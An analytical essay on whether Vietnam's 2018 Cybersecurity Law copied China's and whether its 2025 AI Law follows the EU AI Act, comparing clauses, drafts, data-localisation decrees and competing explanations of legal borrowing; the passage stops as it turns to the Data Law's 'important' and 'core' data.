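# Chinese influence on cyber and AI laws in Vietnam and Southeast Asia

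## How Chinese rules could reach another country's laws, and what would show it

Commentators have linked one technology law in Vietnam, a one-party socialist state bordering China, to Chinese rules and another to European ones. In June 2018 the National Assembly passed a Cybersecurity Law by 423 votes to 15. The press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF) called it "largely a copy-and-paste version" of China's law, which had taken effect a year earlier. In December 2025 the assembly passed a Law on Artificial Intelligence. IAPP's *Vietnam's first standalone AI law*, an analysis from an association of privacy professionals, calls it "a clear manifestation of the Brussels effect", the usual name for the spread of European Union rules to other countries. The Star's *Vietnam AI law takes effect, first in South-East Asia* (2026) likewise compared its requirements for human oversight with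 the EU's AI Act. Both views rely on similarities between the laws, but laws can become similar for several reasons, and identifying the reason usually takes evidence from outside the texts.

### China's Cybersecurity Law and the doctrine behind it

China adopted its Cybersecurity Law in November 2016, and it took effect on 1 June 2017. The law covers the building, running and use of networks in mainland China. Its heaviest duties fall on operators of critical information infrastructure, meaning networks and systems whose failure would harm national security or public welfare. Article 37 requires these operators to keep personal information and "important data" on the mainland (data localisation). They may send such data abroad only when their business requires it and after a security assessment. *The Beijing Effect* (Erie and Streinz, 2021) reports that the delay and cost of these assessments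 led multinationals to store data in China by default. *Vietnam's Cybersecurity Draft Law* (2017), an early comparison in *The Vietnamese* magazine of the Chinese law with Vietnam's draft, notes that the Chinese law also requires online services to verify their users' identities (real-name registration) and network operators to give technical help to the police and state security organs.

China has since amended the law. According to *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), the amendment took effect on 1 January 2026, added AI ethics standards, risk monitoring and safety assessments, and widened the law's reach to foreigners whose activities endanger China's network security. Only the original version existed when Vietnam's drafters were working in 2017 and 2018, so any comparison with their law has to use that version.

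The statute writes into law cyber sovereignty, the doctrine that each state may govern the internet within its borders as it governs its territory. Data sovereignty is the narrower claim that a state may control where data goes. China's government argues for both at the United Nations and at the World Internet Conference, which it has hosted in Wuzhen since 2014.

### What China pushes and what other governments pull

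Erie and Streinz coined the term "Beijing effect" for China's growing influence on how other countries govern data. They attribute that influence partly to what China promotes abroad and partly to what other governments seek from it.

Much of China's push comes through physical infrastructure. Under the Digital Silk Road, the digital part of China's Belt and Road Initiative for infrastructure abroad, Chinese companies lay fibre-optic cable, build data centres and mobile networks, and install cameras for "safe city" projects. Governments also sign non-binding agreements alongside these projects, and most of them stay secret. A country that buys a network also gets the technical standards built into it, whatever its parliament does. China also trains foreign officials and promotes data sovereignty in international bodies. But it has mostly refrained from writing its data rules into treaties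 or making other countries match them, which Erie and Streinz see as a sharp difference from the United States and the EU.

Erie and Streinz, in *Understanding China's Growing Influence in Global Data Governance*, give more weight to China's appeal than to pressure from Beijing. Chinese equipment is often both cheap and good. Many governments also want to control data while growing their digital economies quickly, and China seems to have achieved both, so some adopt parts of its approach without being pressed to. Erie and Streinz cite Vietnam's borrowing from China's 2017 Cybersecurity Law as an example, but only in one sentence and without setting out the evidence. They also argue that keeping data at home gives a government legal control but may not give it full practical control. If a Chinese company built and maintains the data centre, that company answers in varying degrees to the Chinese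 Communist Party. They conclude that data sovereignty is "illusory" for most developing countries.

Vietnam also belongs to two trade agreements that treat data localisation rules differently. The CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement, favours cross-border data flows and restricts such rules. RCEP, which China and the ten countries of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations signed in 2020 with several other states, leaves Vietnam nearly free to adopt them because it lets each government judge for itself what restrictions it needs.

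Erie and Streinz offer this account as an alternative to a simpler thesis, popular with think tanks, that China exports "digital authoritarianism" by selling the technology of control, and that its values and system of government spread with the technology. They accept many of the findings behind that thesis but dispute its assumptions. The first is that there is a China model to export. Scholars cannot agree on what the model is, and the Chinese party-state grew out of a history that no other country shares. The second is that non-democratic governments are interchangeable, so that a quasi-military regime and a one-party state would use the same template for the same purpose. The third is that the transfer runs one way, with China deciding and the host country accepting.

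Their main counter-evidence comes from fieldwork in Pakistan between 2017 and 2020. One country can show that the simple thesis can fail, but the fieldwork doesn't test it in Southeast Asia. They also give shorter examples of host countries that resisted. In February 2020 a court in São Paulo suspended plans for facial-recognition cameras in the city's metro on data-protection grounds. Huawei had seemed likely to seek the contract. India banned 59 Chinese apps.

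The Brussels effect works through companies. The legal scholar Anu Bradford, who named it, argues that a large market with strict rules and the capacity to enforce them can set standards far beyond its borders. A firm that must obey the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in Europe may find it simplest to obey it everywhere. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes how such a firm may then lobby other governments to adopt the same rules. Governments also have their own reason to follow the EU, since personal data moves more easily from Europe to countries whose protection the EU judges adequate. By contrast, firms comply with Chinese data law inside China and keep that business separate, as Apple did when it moved Chinese users' iCloud accounts to mainland data centres with a local partner. Many writers now use "Brussels effect" more loosely, for any foreign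 law modelled on an EU law, and the term fits Vietnam's AI law in this looser sense.

### Four explanations of similar laws

RSF's phrase implies copying, which scholars call emulation when a government deliberately models its law on another country's. The best textual evidence would be wording that two drafters would be unlikely to choose independently, such as an odd technical term, a long list in the same order, or a provision that makes sense only in the country it came from. Records of who advised the drafters would be even better evidence.

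Vietnam's drafters had ample time to borrow clauses from China's cybersecurity law, but the dates give less support to the idea that China's law prompted Vietnam to legislate. *The Vietnamese* noted that Vietnam's Ministry of Public Security, the police and internal security ministry, sent its proposal to the government five days after China's law took effect. Five days is too short to copy a law, but the Chinese text had been final since November 2016. The ministry formed its drafting team in late March 2017, so the team could consult that text from the start. Yet by the official account, the National Assembly had put a cybersecurity law on its agenda in July 2016, before China adopted its own.

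The drafters' stated sources are also only partial evidence of influence. The ministry told the government that it had studied the laws of China, Japan, the Czech Republic, South Korea and the United States. This shows that the drafters looked at Chinese law, but not what they took from it. The magazine's writer found the two texts almost identical but cautioned that he had no evidence of copying and that governments with identical political systems might well choose identical tools.

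The second explanation builds on that caution. Bui and Lee (2023) develop it at length in *Comparative Cybersecurity Law in Socialist Asia*. They attribute the likeness between the two laws partly to the rapid spread of China's law to Vietnam, but they think three things the two states already shared shaped it "more deeply": a socialist state, a socialist idea of legality and a state-centred approach to human rights. This explanation would be stronger if Vietnam imposed the same duties before 2016, or if similar governments with few Chinese contacts wrote similar laws. Laws with the same aims but different wording would also fit it. Justin Sherman, writing in The Diplomat in 2019, placed Vietnam's law close to Beijing's practice because it dealt openly with spying on citizens and controlling information, and much less with threats such as phishing. Two governments could share that purpose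 without either having read the other's law.

Drafters may also combine parts of several foreign laws, as Vietnam's appear to have done with its AI law. Le (2026), in *Vietnam’s New AI Law Balances Innovation Push With Tight State Control*, reports that the law draws notably on the EU's AI Act, and that an official at a Ministry of Science and Technology institute compared its level of safety with South Korea's framework and its support for development with Japan's. Lawyers whom Le quotes say its prohibitions are deliberately broader than the EU's detailed list and leave local authorities wide powers. A statute whose clauses trace to different countries would be evidence of this kind of selection, ideally with drafting papers that name those countries.

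China's later data laws took inspiration from the GDPR (Su and Zhang, 2025, *Adaptive Sovereignty*). A Vietnamese clause that matches a Chinese one may therefore have originated in European law and reached Vietnam either through China or by another route. Only features that one legal model has and the others lack can distinguish these routes. A local storage requirement alone is weak evidence of Chinese influence, since governments of many kinds want local storage. Combining it with a state security assessment before data leaves the country would be stronger evidence, because the main question under European law is whether the destination protects the data well enough.

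Finally, a country can depend on Chinese technology without borrowing any Chinese law. Brazil's data protection law resembles the GDPR in its core, yet Huawei's facial-recognition cameras have been installed in Campinas, a major city in São Paulo state. Evidence of that relationship would come from contracts, from who owns and maintains the data centres, and from who can access the data, not from comparing statutes. Likewise, a police force's purchase of Chinese cameras does not show that the country's legislators studied Chinese law.

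A law can fit more than one of these explanations. Similar political systems make borrowing easier, and a ministry that consults five foreign laws may still copy most of its draft from one of them.

### The Uzbek case and the market in foreign law

The evidence from Uzbekistan goes beyond resemblance. Erie and Lin (2025), in *The Travels and Travails of Chinese Law in Inter-Asia*, begin with a sequence of events. In 2019 China hosted officials from 36 Belt and Road countries for training on cyberspace, big data and media management. Later that year Uzbekistan introduced a data protection law and a set of presidential decrees on information technology. The sequence alone proves little, and Erie and Lin do not say whether Uzbek officials attended the training.

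Two further pieces of evidence strengthen the case. Uzbekistan's Ministry of Justice has described legal cooperation with China on cyber matters as among its most effective partnerships. In interviews in 2021, Uzbek legal practitioners and scholars also said that the inter-ministerial groups that draft the country's laws explicitly borrow conceptual frameworks from Chinese statutes. The interviews provide testimony about what drafters did, which a comparison of texts cannot. But saying that drafters borrowed concepts is a weaker claim than saying they borrowed clauses, and Erie and Lin do not match the Uzbek provisions against the Chinese ones. Uzbekistan also takes advice on cybersecurity law from several other countries.

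Erie and Lin use such cases to correct the standard picture of a legal transplant, a term that the legal historian Alan Watson made popular in the 1970s for the movement of a rule or a legal system from one country to another. In that picture, a law passes from a donor to a recipient, seemingly by itself. Erie and Lin object that laws are moved by ministers, judges, consultants and trainees, each with their own aims, and that recipients deal with many donors at once. Officials go "law shopping", comparing what China, Japan, France, Russia or the EU offer and altering what they take. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* predicts that developing economies will choose among the competing models more by the cost of adopting them than by the quality of the rights they protect.

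Erie and Do (2021), in *Law and Development Minus Legal Transplants*, find that China has largely avoided transplanting its law abroad, and they suggest several reasons. Chinese law has little prestige and a reputation for poor enforcement, few foreign lawyers can read it, and rewriting other countries' statutes is hard to reconcile with Beijing's insistence on sovereignty. Much of Chinese law was also borrowed from other countries, so a government can often go to the original source instead.

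Vietnam has one well-documented case of Chinese help with a bill, though it concerned special economic zones. The drafters studied several countries and learned most from China. Experts from a research centre at Shenzhen University advised them through visits, workshops and two-week training courses. In 2018 protesters denounced the bill as a gift to Chinese investors, and the government dropped it. The National Assembly passed the Cybersecurity Law in June 2018, despite protests against both measures. Erie and Lin think that law's drafters probably borrowed from China, but they could not establish who, if anyone, gave them the Chinese text. Secrecy surrounds any law on national security and would have hidden any Chinese advisers, so the lack of a record of them is weak evidence either way.

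## Vietnam's 2018 Cybersecurity Law beside China's

Nobody has established who gave Vietnam's drafters the Chinese text, so the argument about copying rests largely on the wording of the two laws. In November 2017 the writer Trinh Huu Long listed seven parallels between them in the magazine *Luat Khoa*. *The Vietnamese* published the list in English, along with his caution that he had no proof of copying. But Trinh was working from the fourth draft of Vietnam's law, and some of the clauses he cited later changed or disappeared. *Vietnam’s Controversial New Cybersecurity Law Raises Questions* (2018), a briefing by the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins, counts more than a dozen drafts before the National Assembly passed the law on 12 June 2018.

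### The seven parallels and the law as passed

The table compares DigiChina's Stanford-hosted translation of China's law, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2018); the fourth draft of Vietnam's law, as The Vietnamese described it; and an English version of the National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Cybersecurity* (2018).

| Subject | China's law | Vietnam's fourth draft | Vietnam's law as passed |
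|---|---|---|---|
| Critical systems | Art. 31: communications, power, transport, water, finance, e-government and others | Art. 9: similar sectors, plus military systems, state secrets, chemicals and medicine | Art. 10: much the same as the draft |
| Banned content | Art. 12: subversion, separatism, extremism, obscenity, false information and more | Art. 22: technical measures against anti-state content | Arts 8 and 16: longer lists; Art. 26: removal within 24 hours of a request |
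| Users' identity | Art. 24: no real identity, no service | Arts 33 and 47: the same rule | Art. 26: services must authenticate registration details |
| Data storage | Art. 37: critical operators store data at home; security assessment before export | Arts 34 and 48: servers in Vietnam; security assessment before export | Art. 26: online services that process user data store it in Vietnam; no export assessment |
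| Help to security agencies | Art. 28: technical support and assistance | Arts 45–47: cooperation, including users' identities | Art. 26: user information on written request |
| Product standards | Arts 22 and 23: mandatory standards | Art. 46: mandatory standards | No general duty |
| Equipment for critical systems | Art. 35: security review of purchases | Arts 11, 16 and 48: review before use or upgrade | Arts 12, 13 and 17: inspection before use |

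The duty on product standards disappeared, and the rules on identity and storage changed considerably. The other four parallels remained, though some are weaker evidence of copying than they appear.

Both laws single out critical systems and let the government decide which ones qualify. Their lists of sectors overlap, though Trinh also counted media and publishing as common to both, and China's Article 31 names neither. But Vietnam had a similar category before China's law existed, so its drafters did not need to take the idea from China. VIBonline's *So sánh Luật An toàn thông tin mạng và dự thảo Luật* (2017) compared the draft cybersecurity law with Vietnam's 2015 Law on Network Information Security and found that the draft's definition of systems "critical for national security" overlapped with the older category of nationally important information systems.

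The two laws ban content for similar reasons, but much of the Vietnamese wording has a local history. Vietnam's law forbids denying revolutionary achievements and insulting national heroes, offences that China's Article 12 does not list. It also forbids propaganda against the Socialist Republic of Vietnam. *Human Right Concerns in Vietnam’s Cybersecurity Law* (Nguyen, Bui and Phung, 2022) notes that prosecutors have long used this language to jail activists and journalists. Its examples include a judgment against the activist Phan Kim Khanh in 2017, a year before the law passed.

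Vietnam's law is more specific than China's about the help security agencies can require. China's Article 28 requires "technical support and assistance", while Vietnam's Article 26 requires companies to hand over user information when the Ministry of Public Security asks in writing. *Cybersecurity with Chinese Characteristics* (2025), a report by the freedom-of-expression organisation ARTICLE 19, argues that both laws also turn ordinary users into informants. However, China's Article 14 gives people a right to report threats to cybersecurity, whereas Vietnam's Article 42 makes reporting them a duty.

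Both countries check equipment for the same purpose, but different agencies run the checks. In China, the cyberspace authorities and other departments organise a security review when operators buy products that might affect national security. In Vietnam, the police ministry inspects equipment before it goes into use, except in military systems. The ministry also holds most of the other powers under the Vietnamese law.

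Vietnam loosened its identity rule before passing the law. The fourth draft, like Article 24 of China's law, required services to turn away anyone who withheld their real identity. The law as passed only requires services to authenticate the information users submit when they register. ARTICLE 19 reports that a stricter rule, Decree 147, has required social networks to verify users through a local phone number or identity card since 25 December 2024.

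Even if Vietnam's drafters copied from China's law, they left out a good deal of it. Articles 41 to 43 of China's law require companies to obtain consent before collecting personal information and let people demand that errors be corrected and unlawfully used data deleted. Vietnam's 2018 law has no equivalent rights, perhaps because the 2015 law already dealt with information in private hands. Vietnam's law also put cybersecurity under the leadership of the Communist Party, in Article 4, before China's did. China's 2017 text has no such clause among its general provisions, but Article 3 of the amended version, translated by CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, includes one.

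### Data localisation, from the draft to Decree 53

The fourth draft's rules on data storage came closest to China's. Its Article 34 required foreign companies to obtain a licence, open a local office and keep the servers holding Vietnamese users' data in Vietnam. Its Article 48 required personal information and "important data" concerning national security to stay in the country, with a security assessment before any of it went abroad. Article 37 of China's law uses the same two terms and requires the same assessment. This overlap is the best textual evidence that the drafters borrowed from China, but Vietnam did not enact the provisions in that form.

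Article 26 of the law as passed drops the assessment but covers far more companies than China's rule. It applies to any domestic or foreign company that provides services over telecom networks or the internet in Vietnam and collects, uses, analyses or processes certain data there. These data include personal information, information about users' relationships and data users generate. Companies must store the data in Vietnam for a period the government sets, and foreign companies must also open a branch or representative office there. The article does not prohibit keeping a second copy abroad.

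On paper, a small foreign gaming site therefore had a duty that China's Article 37 would impose only on an operator of critical infrastructure. But Trinh Phuong Thao (2022), in *Decree 53/2022*, explains that the authorities did not enforce the storage rule for several years because they had no implementing regulations. The government issued those regulations, Decree 53, on 15 August 2022, and they took effect on 1 October.

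The decree treats Vietnamese and foreign companies differently. According to *Vietnam*, a briefing by the law firm DFDL, Vietnamese companies, including those with foreign investors, had to store the data in Vietnam from 1 October 2022. Foreign companies are covered only if they work in one of ten sectors, which include social networks, e-commerce, online payments, video games and messaging. Even then, according to Mondaq's *What are the data localisation implications of Viet Nam's Decree No. 53/2022*, they must store data only if someone has used their service to break the law, the Ministry of Public Security's cybercrime department has asked them in writing to help deal with it, and they have failed to comply adequately or have obstructed the authorities.

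A Vietnamese online shop must therefore store its customers' data in Vietnam from the start, while a foreign social network with many more Vietnamese users may keep its data abroad as long as it satisfies the ministry. Global Referral Group's *How are foreign investors need to prepare for Vietnam's data localization regulation* puts the minimum storage period at 24 months from the ministry's request. It adds that the decree does not make clear whether this period applies to domestic companies, which receive no request.

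Vietnam's data localisation rule differs from China's in ways that simple copying does not explain well. China's rule covers a limited class of operators, applies to them automatically and controls which data leaves the country. Vietnam's rule is much wider on paper, but it applies to foreign companies only after a dispute and does not control data exports. ARTICLE 19 calls Decree 53 a compromise in which foreign companies avoid local storage if they remove content and provide user data when the government asks. For these companies, the storage requirement therefore works mainly as a threat to make them comply with such requests.

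The threat suits Vietnam's need to bargain with foreign companies that China largely keeps out. Bui and Lee point out that Vietnam has no Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign sites, and no home-grown substitutes for Google, Facebook and YouTube. The Diplomat reported that immediately after the law took effect in January 2019, the government accused Facebook of breaking it by leaving "slanderous" content about the government online. The government did not issue a decree to implement the storage rule until more than three years later.

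The ministry continued to seek control over data exports. According to ARTICLE 19, Decree 13 of 2023 allows the ministry to use loosely defined security grounds to stop companies from sending personal data abroad.

### Who wanted the law, and who opposed it

The National Assembly had scheduled a cybersecurity law in July 2016, but the Communist Party had been working towards tighter control of the internet for longer than that. Nguyen and colleagues trace the law to a 2012 Party resolution and three directives. The resolution concerned infrastructure for an industrial economy, so it is a weak basis for a law on online speech. One of the directives, on managing the digital press and social networks, is much more closely related. These documents help explain why Vietnam wanted such a law, but not where the drafters found particular clauses.

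Nguyen and colleagues write that Tran Dai Quang is usually considered the mastermind behind the law. He was Minister of Public Security until he became president in 2016, and ARTICLE 19 reports that he continued to instruct the ministry on the draft as president. In August 2017 he called for foreign companies to store data locally and for stronger control over social networks. Both proposals were among the most contested parts of the draft.

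The Ministry of Public Security had its own stake in a new statute. VIBonline's comparison showed that the same important information systems would fall under both the 2015 law and the new one, so their operators would have two sets of duties and answer to both the Ministry of Information and Communications and the Ministry of Public Security. Filling a purely technical gap in the law would hardly have required so much duplication. More likely, the police ministry wanted its own authority over networks, though this is an inference from the overlap and officials have not said so. The National Assembly has since removed the duplication by merging the two statutes in a successor law passed in December 2025, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Issues New Cybersecurity Law* (2025).

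Thirteen Vietnamese technology associations asked for the law to be postponed. In a draft report to the National Assembly, quoted by Nguyen and colleagues, the government conceded that online monitoring and restrictions on information might affect human rights. Bui and Lee report that on 10 June 2018 thousands of people protested in Hanoi, Ho Chi Minh City and at least six other places, fearing for their privacy and freedom of speech. The assembly passed the law two days later. Seventeen US lawmakers urged the heads of Facebook and Google to oppose it.

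Nguyen Phu Trong, then the Party's general secretary, defended the law in remarks that ARTICLE 19 quotes. He said it was "necessary to protect the regime" and that people could not be allowed to say whatever they wanted. He also said that many other countries had such laws.

### Testing the explanations

ARTICLE 19 makes the fullest case that Chinese norms shaped the law, and its best evidence predates both countries' laws. In 2010 Nguyen The Ky, a Party propaganda official, cited China's internet laws as a model in the propaganda committee's magazine. In 2011 the Party newspaper *Nhan Dan* examined China's content rules, real-name registration and firewalls. In 2012 the army's website published an article, to which Ky contributed, on lessons from China, including its requirement that internet providers keep their servers in the country. Party officials were studying Chinese practice on three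 subjects of the later law well before it was drafted. But these were propaganda officials, and the security ministry wrote the draft. The articles show that Chinese ideas were circulating in the Party, but not how any of them reached the text.

Some of ARTICLE 19's other evidence is weaker. It describes agreements between the two countries' security ministries on training, equipment and fighting online slander of the Party and state, but these were made in December 2023 and January 2024, more than five years after the law passed. It also says that a book Quang published in 2015 drew inspiration from a speech Xi Jinping gave in 2018, which is impossible. Quang may have quoted an earlier speech, but the claim cannot count as evidence as written. ARTICLE 19 is also campaigning against the spread of Chinese digital norms, so it has a reason to emphasise similarities. For example, it lists real-name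 registration and data localisation among the close parallels but says little about how the Vietnamese clauses differ from China's.

Bui and Lee's explanation combines direct borrowing from China with institutions the two states already shared, and it accounts for more of the record. Shared institutions can explain why both laws, though worded differently, protect the ruling party from criticism. Borrowing better explains the fourth draft's export clause, since two similar governments would be unlikely to arrive separately at the same terms and the same assessment. The drafters may have taken the clause from China and reworked it under pressure from companies and other parts of the government. It is not known which objection led to which change.

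One of the shared institutions Bui and Lee name, a socialist idea of legality, does not easily explain the Cybersecurity Law's rules on access to user data. Nguyen and colleagues point out that Vietnamese law normally requires officials to get a warrant from the procuracy, the state prosecution service, before searching someone's belongings or private information. The Cybersecurity Law lets the Ministry of Public Security obtain user data without approval from the procuracy or a court. Nguyen and colleagues see this as a departure from Vietnam's own legal tradition. The departure could instead be the result of a ministry writing rules for itself.

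Bui and Lee also find a basic difference in what the two laws set out to protect. Article 1 of China's law names "cyberspace sovereignty", while Vietnam's law refers to "national cyberspace", defined as the part of cyberspace that the government establishes, manages and controls. Bui and Lee take this as a sign that Vietnam treats the internet as a global network beyond national sovereignty. They attribute the difference to the worldwide spread of cybersecurity law and to Vietnam's different approach to development. However, the wording of the law is limited evidence of what Vietnamese officials believe. According to ARTICLE 19, a prime minister's decision used the term "cyberspace sovereignty" in January 2014. To Lam, one of the law's main architects and now the Party's general secretary, published a book with that term in its title in 2022. Article 21 of Vietnam's law also allows the authorities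 to disconnect international network gateways in an emergency.

Vietnamese officials have also defended the law by pointing to Western countries. In 2019 Major General Nguyen Minh Chinh, who headed the ministry's cybercrime department, cited the White House's National Cyber Strategy and an Australian law as evidence that Vietnam's law was normal. Both date from 2018, after the ministry had submitted its proposal, so they can hardly have inspired the law. Nguyen and colleagues also reject the comparison on substance, because the American strategy endorses free expression online and the Australian law protects critical infrastructure from foreign control.

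Nguyen and colleagues accept a narrower version of Chinh's argument. Germany has required telecom companies to supply customer details to a database that other agencies can search, and American law gives intelligence agencies wide access to foreigners' communications. Many democracies have some form of data localisation. Of the duties in Article 26, they single out only the order to cut users off from telecom services as lacking an international precedent. They are more troubled by the law's vague idea of national security and the absence of independent review. If they are right, the duty to hand over user information, like the duty to store data locally, is too common to be much evidence that Vietnam copied China.

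Experts from Shenzhen advised the drafters of the special economic zone bill, but the government still dropped it in 2018, so Chinese advice was not enough to get a bill passed. Nobody has shown that such advice was necessary for Vietnam to write a law resembling China's. The protests against the bill also gave officials a reason to play down Chinese sources afterwards. In 2017 the Ministry of Public Security listed China among the countries whose laws it had studied. In 2019 Chinh cited the United States and Australia. He may have been avoiding an awkward comparison with China, or answering the Western governments that criticised the law at the United Nations that year.

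## Vietnam's data and AI laws since 2024

Between November 2024 and November 2026, Vietnam passed six laws on data and digital technology. The National Assembly of Vietnam passed the first, the *Law on Data* (2024), on 30 November 2024, and it took effect the following July. In June 2025 the assembly passed the Personal Data Protection Law and the Law on Digital Technology Industry, which contained Vietnam's first framework for AI. Both took effect on 1 January 2026.

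On 10 December 2025 the assembly passed the AI Law and a new Cybersecurity Law. VnExpress' *National Assembly passes first-ever Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 429 of 434 deputies voted for the AI Law. The AI Law took effect on 1 March 2026 and repealed the AI chapter of the digital technology law, which had been in force for two months. The new Cybersecurity Law replaced the 2015 and 2018 laws on 1 July 2026, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam’s new Cybersecurity Law to come into effect 1 July 2026* (2026). Its last public draft restored a data localisation duty, but Tilleke & Gibbins noted after the vote that official reports did not mention whether the final law kept it.

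The assembly passed the sixth law, which covers data security, on 20 November 2026, according to Báo Mới's *Quốc hội thông qua các dự án luật* (2026). *Luật An ninh dữ liệu thiết lập cơ chế bảo vệ* (Nam Anh, 2026) reports that it passed with 468 of 474 votes and takes effect on 1 July 2027.

The Ministry of Science and Technology prepared the AI Law. The Ministry of Public Security drafted the Data Law, the Personal Data Protection Law, the new Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law. If each ministry follows its own foreign model, the AI Law should resemble European law and the other four should resemble Chinese law.

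### What the AI Law requires

The government's English translation, VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), divides responsibility mainly among three roles. A developer designs, builds or trains a system and controls its technical methods. A provider puts the system on the market or into use under its own name. A deployer uses it in professional or commercial work. A laboratory that builds a diagnostic tool, a software company that sells it and a hospital that uses it therefore have different duties.

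The law sorts systems into three risk levels. High-risk systems could significantly harm life, health, legal rights or national security. Medium-risk systems could confuse or manipulate people who do not realise they are dealing with AI. All other systems are low-risk. Providers classify their own systems and must notify the science ministry of any medium- or high-risk system before putting it into use.

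The government set out the detailed rules on 30 April 2026 in Decree 142. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026) says that a national portal will automatically issue an identification code once a provider submits its notice. Providers generally need not disclose source code, model parameters or raw training data. The notice therefore works more like a registration than a licence application. The portal had not opened by early June, a month after the decree took effect.

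High-risk systems must also pass a conformity assessment, which checks that they meet the law's requirements on risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. Providers may do the assessment themselves unless the prime minister has put the system on a list that requires outside certification. If a high-risk system causes damage even though everyone followed the rules, the deployer must compensate the victim and may then seek reimbursement from the provider or developer.

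Viet Nam News' *Government releases list of 'high-risk' AI systems* (2026) describes the 46 systems that the government placed in the highest risk level from 15 August 2026. Thirty-one concern transport, including vehicles that drive without human oversight. Seven concern ethnicity and religion, such as systems that rank applications for policy benefits. Three are in education, two in healthcare, two in banking and one in litigation. The newspaper calls the list a decree, but the law firm Morrison Foerster identifies it as a prime minister's decision. The list has no group for recruitment or police surveillance, although the EU's AI Act treats many systems in both fields as high-risk.

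The law also exempts AI used solely for defence, security or cipher purposes. The EU Act exempts military, defence and national security uses but covers ordinary policing. Vietnam's law does not define "security", so it is unclear how much police work is exempt.

An earlier draft of the AI Law had four risk levels, with "unacceptable" at the top. Baker McKenzie points out that the final version has no such level. Article 7 instead lists prohibited acts, including using fake people or events to deceive people systematically, exploiting children or people with disabilities, and creating false content that could seriously harm national security. Most of these bans depend on what someone uses a system for. The EU Act also prohibits particular practices, such as social scoring, which does not appear in Vietnam's law.

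Much of the law promotes the AI industry. It provides for a national development fund that may accept the risk that projects fail, and for vouchers that help small companies and research groups pay for computing, data and Vietnamese-language models. The science ministry is due to set up the fund in 2026 or 2027, according to VietnamPlus' *AI law takes effect, anchors national governance framework*. Companies can also test systems in a supervised trial, or "sandbox", which may relieve them of some duties.

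### The AI Law beside European and Chinese rules

China has no single AI law like Vietnam's or the EU's. It regulates AI mainly through separate rules on recommendation algorithms (in force since March 2022), generative AI (since August 2023) and labels for AI-generated content (since September 2025).

| Feature | EU AI Act | Vietnam's AI Law | China's AI rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk levels | Unacceptable, high, limited, minimal | High, medium, low | No common scale; extra duties for services that can sway public opinion |
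| Registration | Most stand-alone high-risk systems, in an EU database | Medium- and high-risk systems, with the science ministry | Algorithms that can sway public opinion, with the internet regulator |
| Values | Fundamental rights | Human rights; Vietnam's "cultural values" | "Core socialist values" |
| Labels | Machine-readable marks; disclosure of deepfakes | Machine-readable marks; visible labels on deepfakes | Visible and hidden labels; platforms must check uploads |
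| General-purpose models | Separate duties for their providers | No separate duties | Covered when they power public generative AI services |

The clearest sign of European borrowing is a minor exception in Article 11 of Vietnam's law, which lets artists and film-makers label deepfakes in a way that does not obstruct "the display, performance, or enjoyment of the work". Article 50 of the EU Act has the same exception, with the wording "the display or enjoyment of the work". Vietnam's drafters are unlikely to have arrived at that phrase independently. Vietnam's definition of an AI system also follows the EU's almost phrase by phrase, but the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses nearly the same definition, so the drafters could have taken it from either.

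Like China's algorithm filing, Vietnam's notice to the science ministry puts systems on a government register. But China requires filing when a service can shape public opinion or mobilise people, and the files go to the Cyberspace Administration of China, which also polices online content. Public generative AI services that can influence people in these ways also need a security assessment. Vietnam's notice depends on the risk of harm or confusion, which is closer to the EU's reason for registering systems. Vietnam's AI Law has no special rules for recommendation algorithms.

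Vietnam's AI law also has no equivalent to Article 4 of China's generative AI measures, which obliges companies to uphold core socialist values. The closest provision is a general principle that AI should respect Vietnam's ethical standards and cultural values. However, Article 7 of Vietnam's law bans building or using AI to commit any act that the law prohibits, and the criminal code prohibits propaganda against the state. A Vietnamese chatbot company therefore has reason to stop its chatbot from criticizing the Party.

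Vietnam will also apply its high-risk rules to existing systems before the EU starts applying its own. Existing systems have until 1 March 2027 to comply, or 1 September 2027 in healthcare, education and finance. In July 2026, the National Law Review reported that the EU had postponed its high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Because the EU duties do not yet apply, Bradford's market mechanism can hardly explain Vietnam's rules, and the drafters more likely took them from the EU text.

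### Who sees Brussels in the AI Law

Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026* states that the law took many of its concepts from the EU Act. Lawyers at Baker McKenzie's Vietnamese partner firm wrote the IAPP analysis that called the law a clear case of the Brussels effect. The firm's own note is more cautious and describes many similar terms but also "many discrepancies". The note and the IAPP analysis share an author, so they are not independent assessments.

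In MediaLaws' *Does Vietnam's AI Law signal a new model of AI governance*, Vy Ngo Nguyen Thao argues that Vietnam's AI law borrows the EU's structure but gives the executive far more discretion. Seventeen of the law's 35 articles leave details to later government regulations. Officials could interpret phrases such as "legitimate rights and interests" broadly when they read them together with Vietnam's security laws. The state also regulates, invests in and promotes the AI industry. In Vy's view, the law treats AI partly as infrastructure for regime stability.

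The discretion is real, but it is not evidence of Chinese influence in particular. Vietnamese statutes commonly leave important choices to decrees, such as Decree 53 on data storage, and the EU Act also leaves much of its detail to technical standards and the European Commission. Vy contrasts Vietnam's self-assessment with the outside checks that the EU requires for many high-risk systems, but the EU also lets most providers of stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment tools, assess themselves. The more important difference may be in the rights of people affected by AI. Nong notes in *Novel provisions in the Law on Artificial Intelligence* that Vietnam's law gives them no express right to receive an explanation, object to an automated decision or have a person review it.

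Science minister Nguyen Manh Hung said the draft AI law selectively incorporated the laws and experience of several countries, according to VietnamPlus' *Draft Law on Artificial Intelligence hoped to create enough space for AI*. Ho Duc Thang, who heads a digital technology institute at the ministry, told Bảo Bình (2025), in *Vietnam's Law on AI expected to be issued*, that the law would put Vietnam alongside the EU, South Korea and Japan. He named them because they have AI laws, and they may not have been the drafters' sources. Officials also had reason to leave out China after the protests of 2018. But the law's wording supports the minister's account better than it supports a Chinese origin.

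### "Core" and "important" data

The case for Chinese influence is much stronger in the Data Law. Article 3 defines "important data" as data that may affect defence, security, foreign affairs, the economy, social stability or public health and safety. "Core data" are important data that directly affect those interests. The prime minister decides the list of data in each category.

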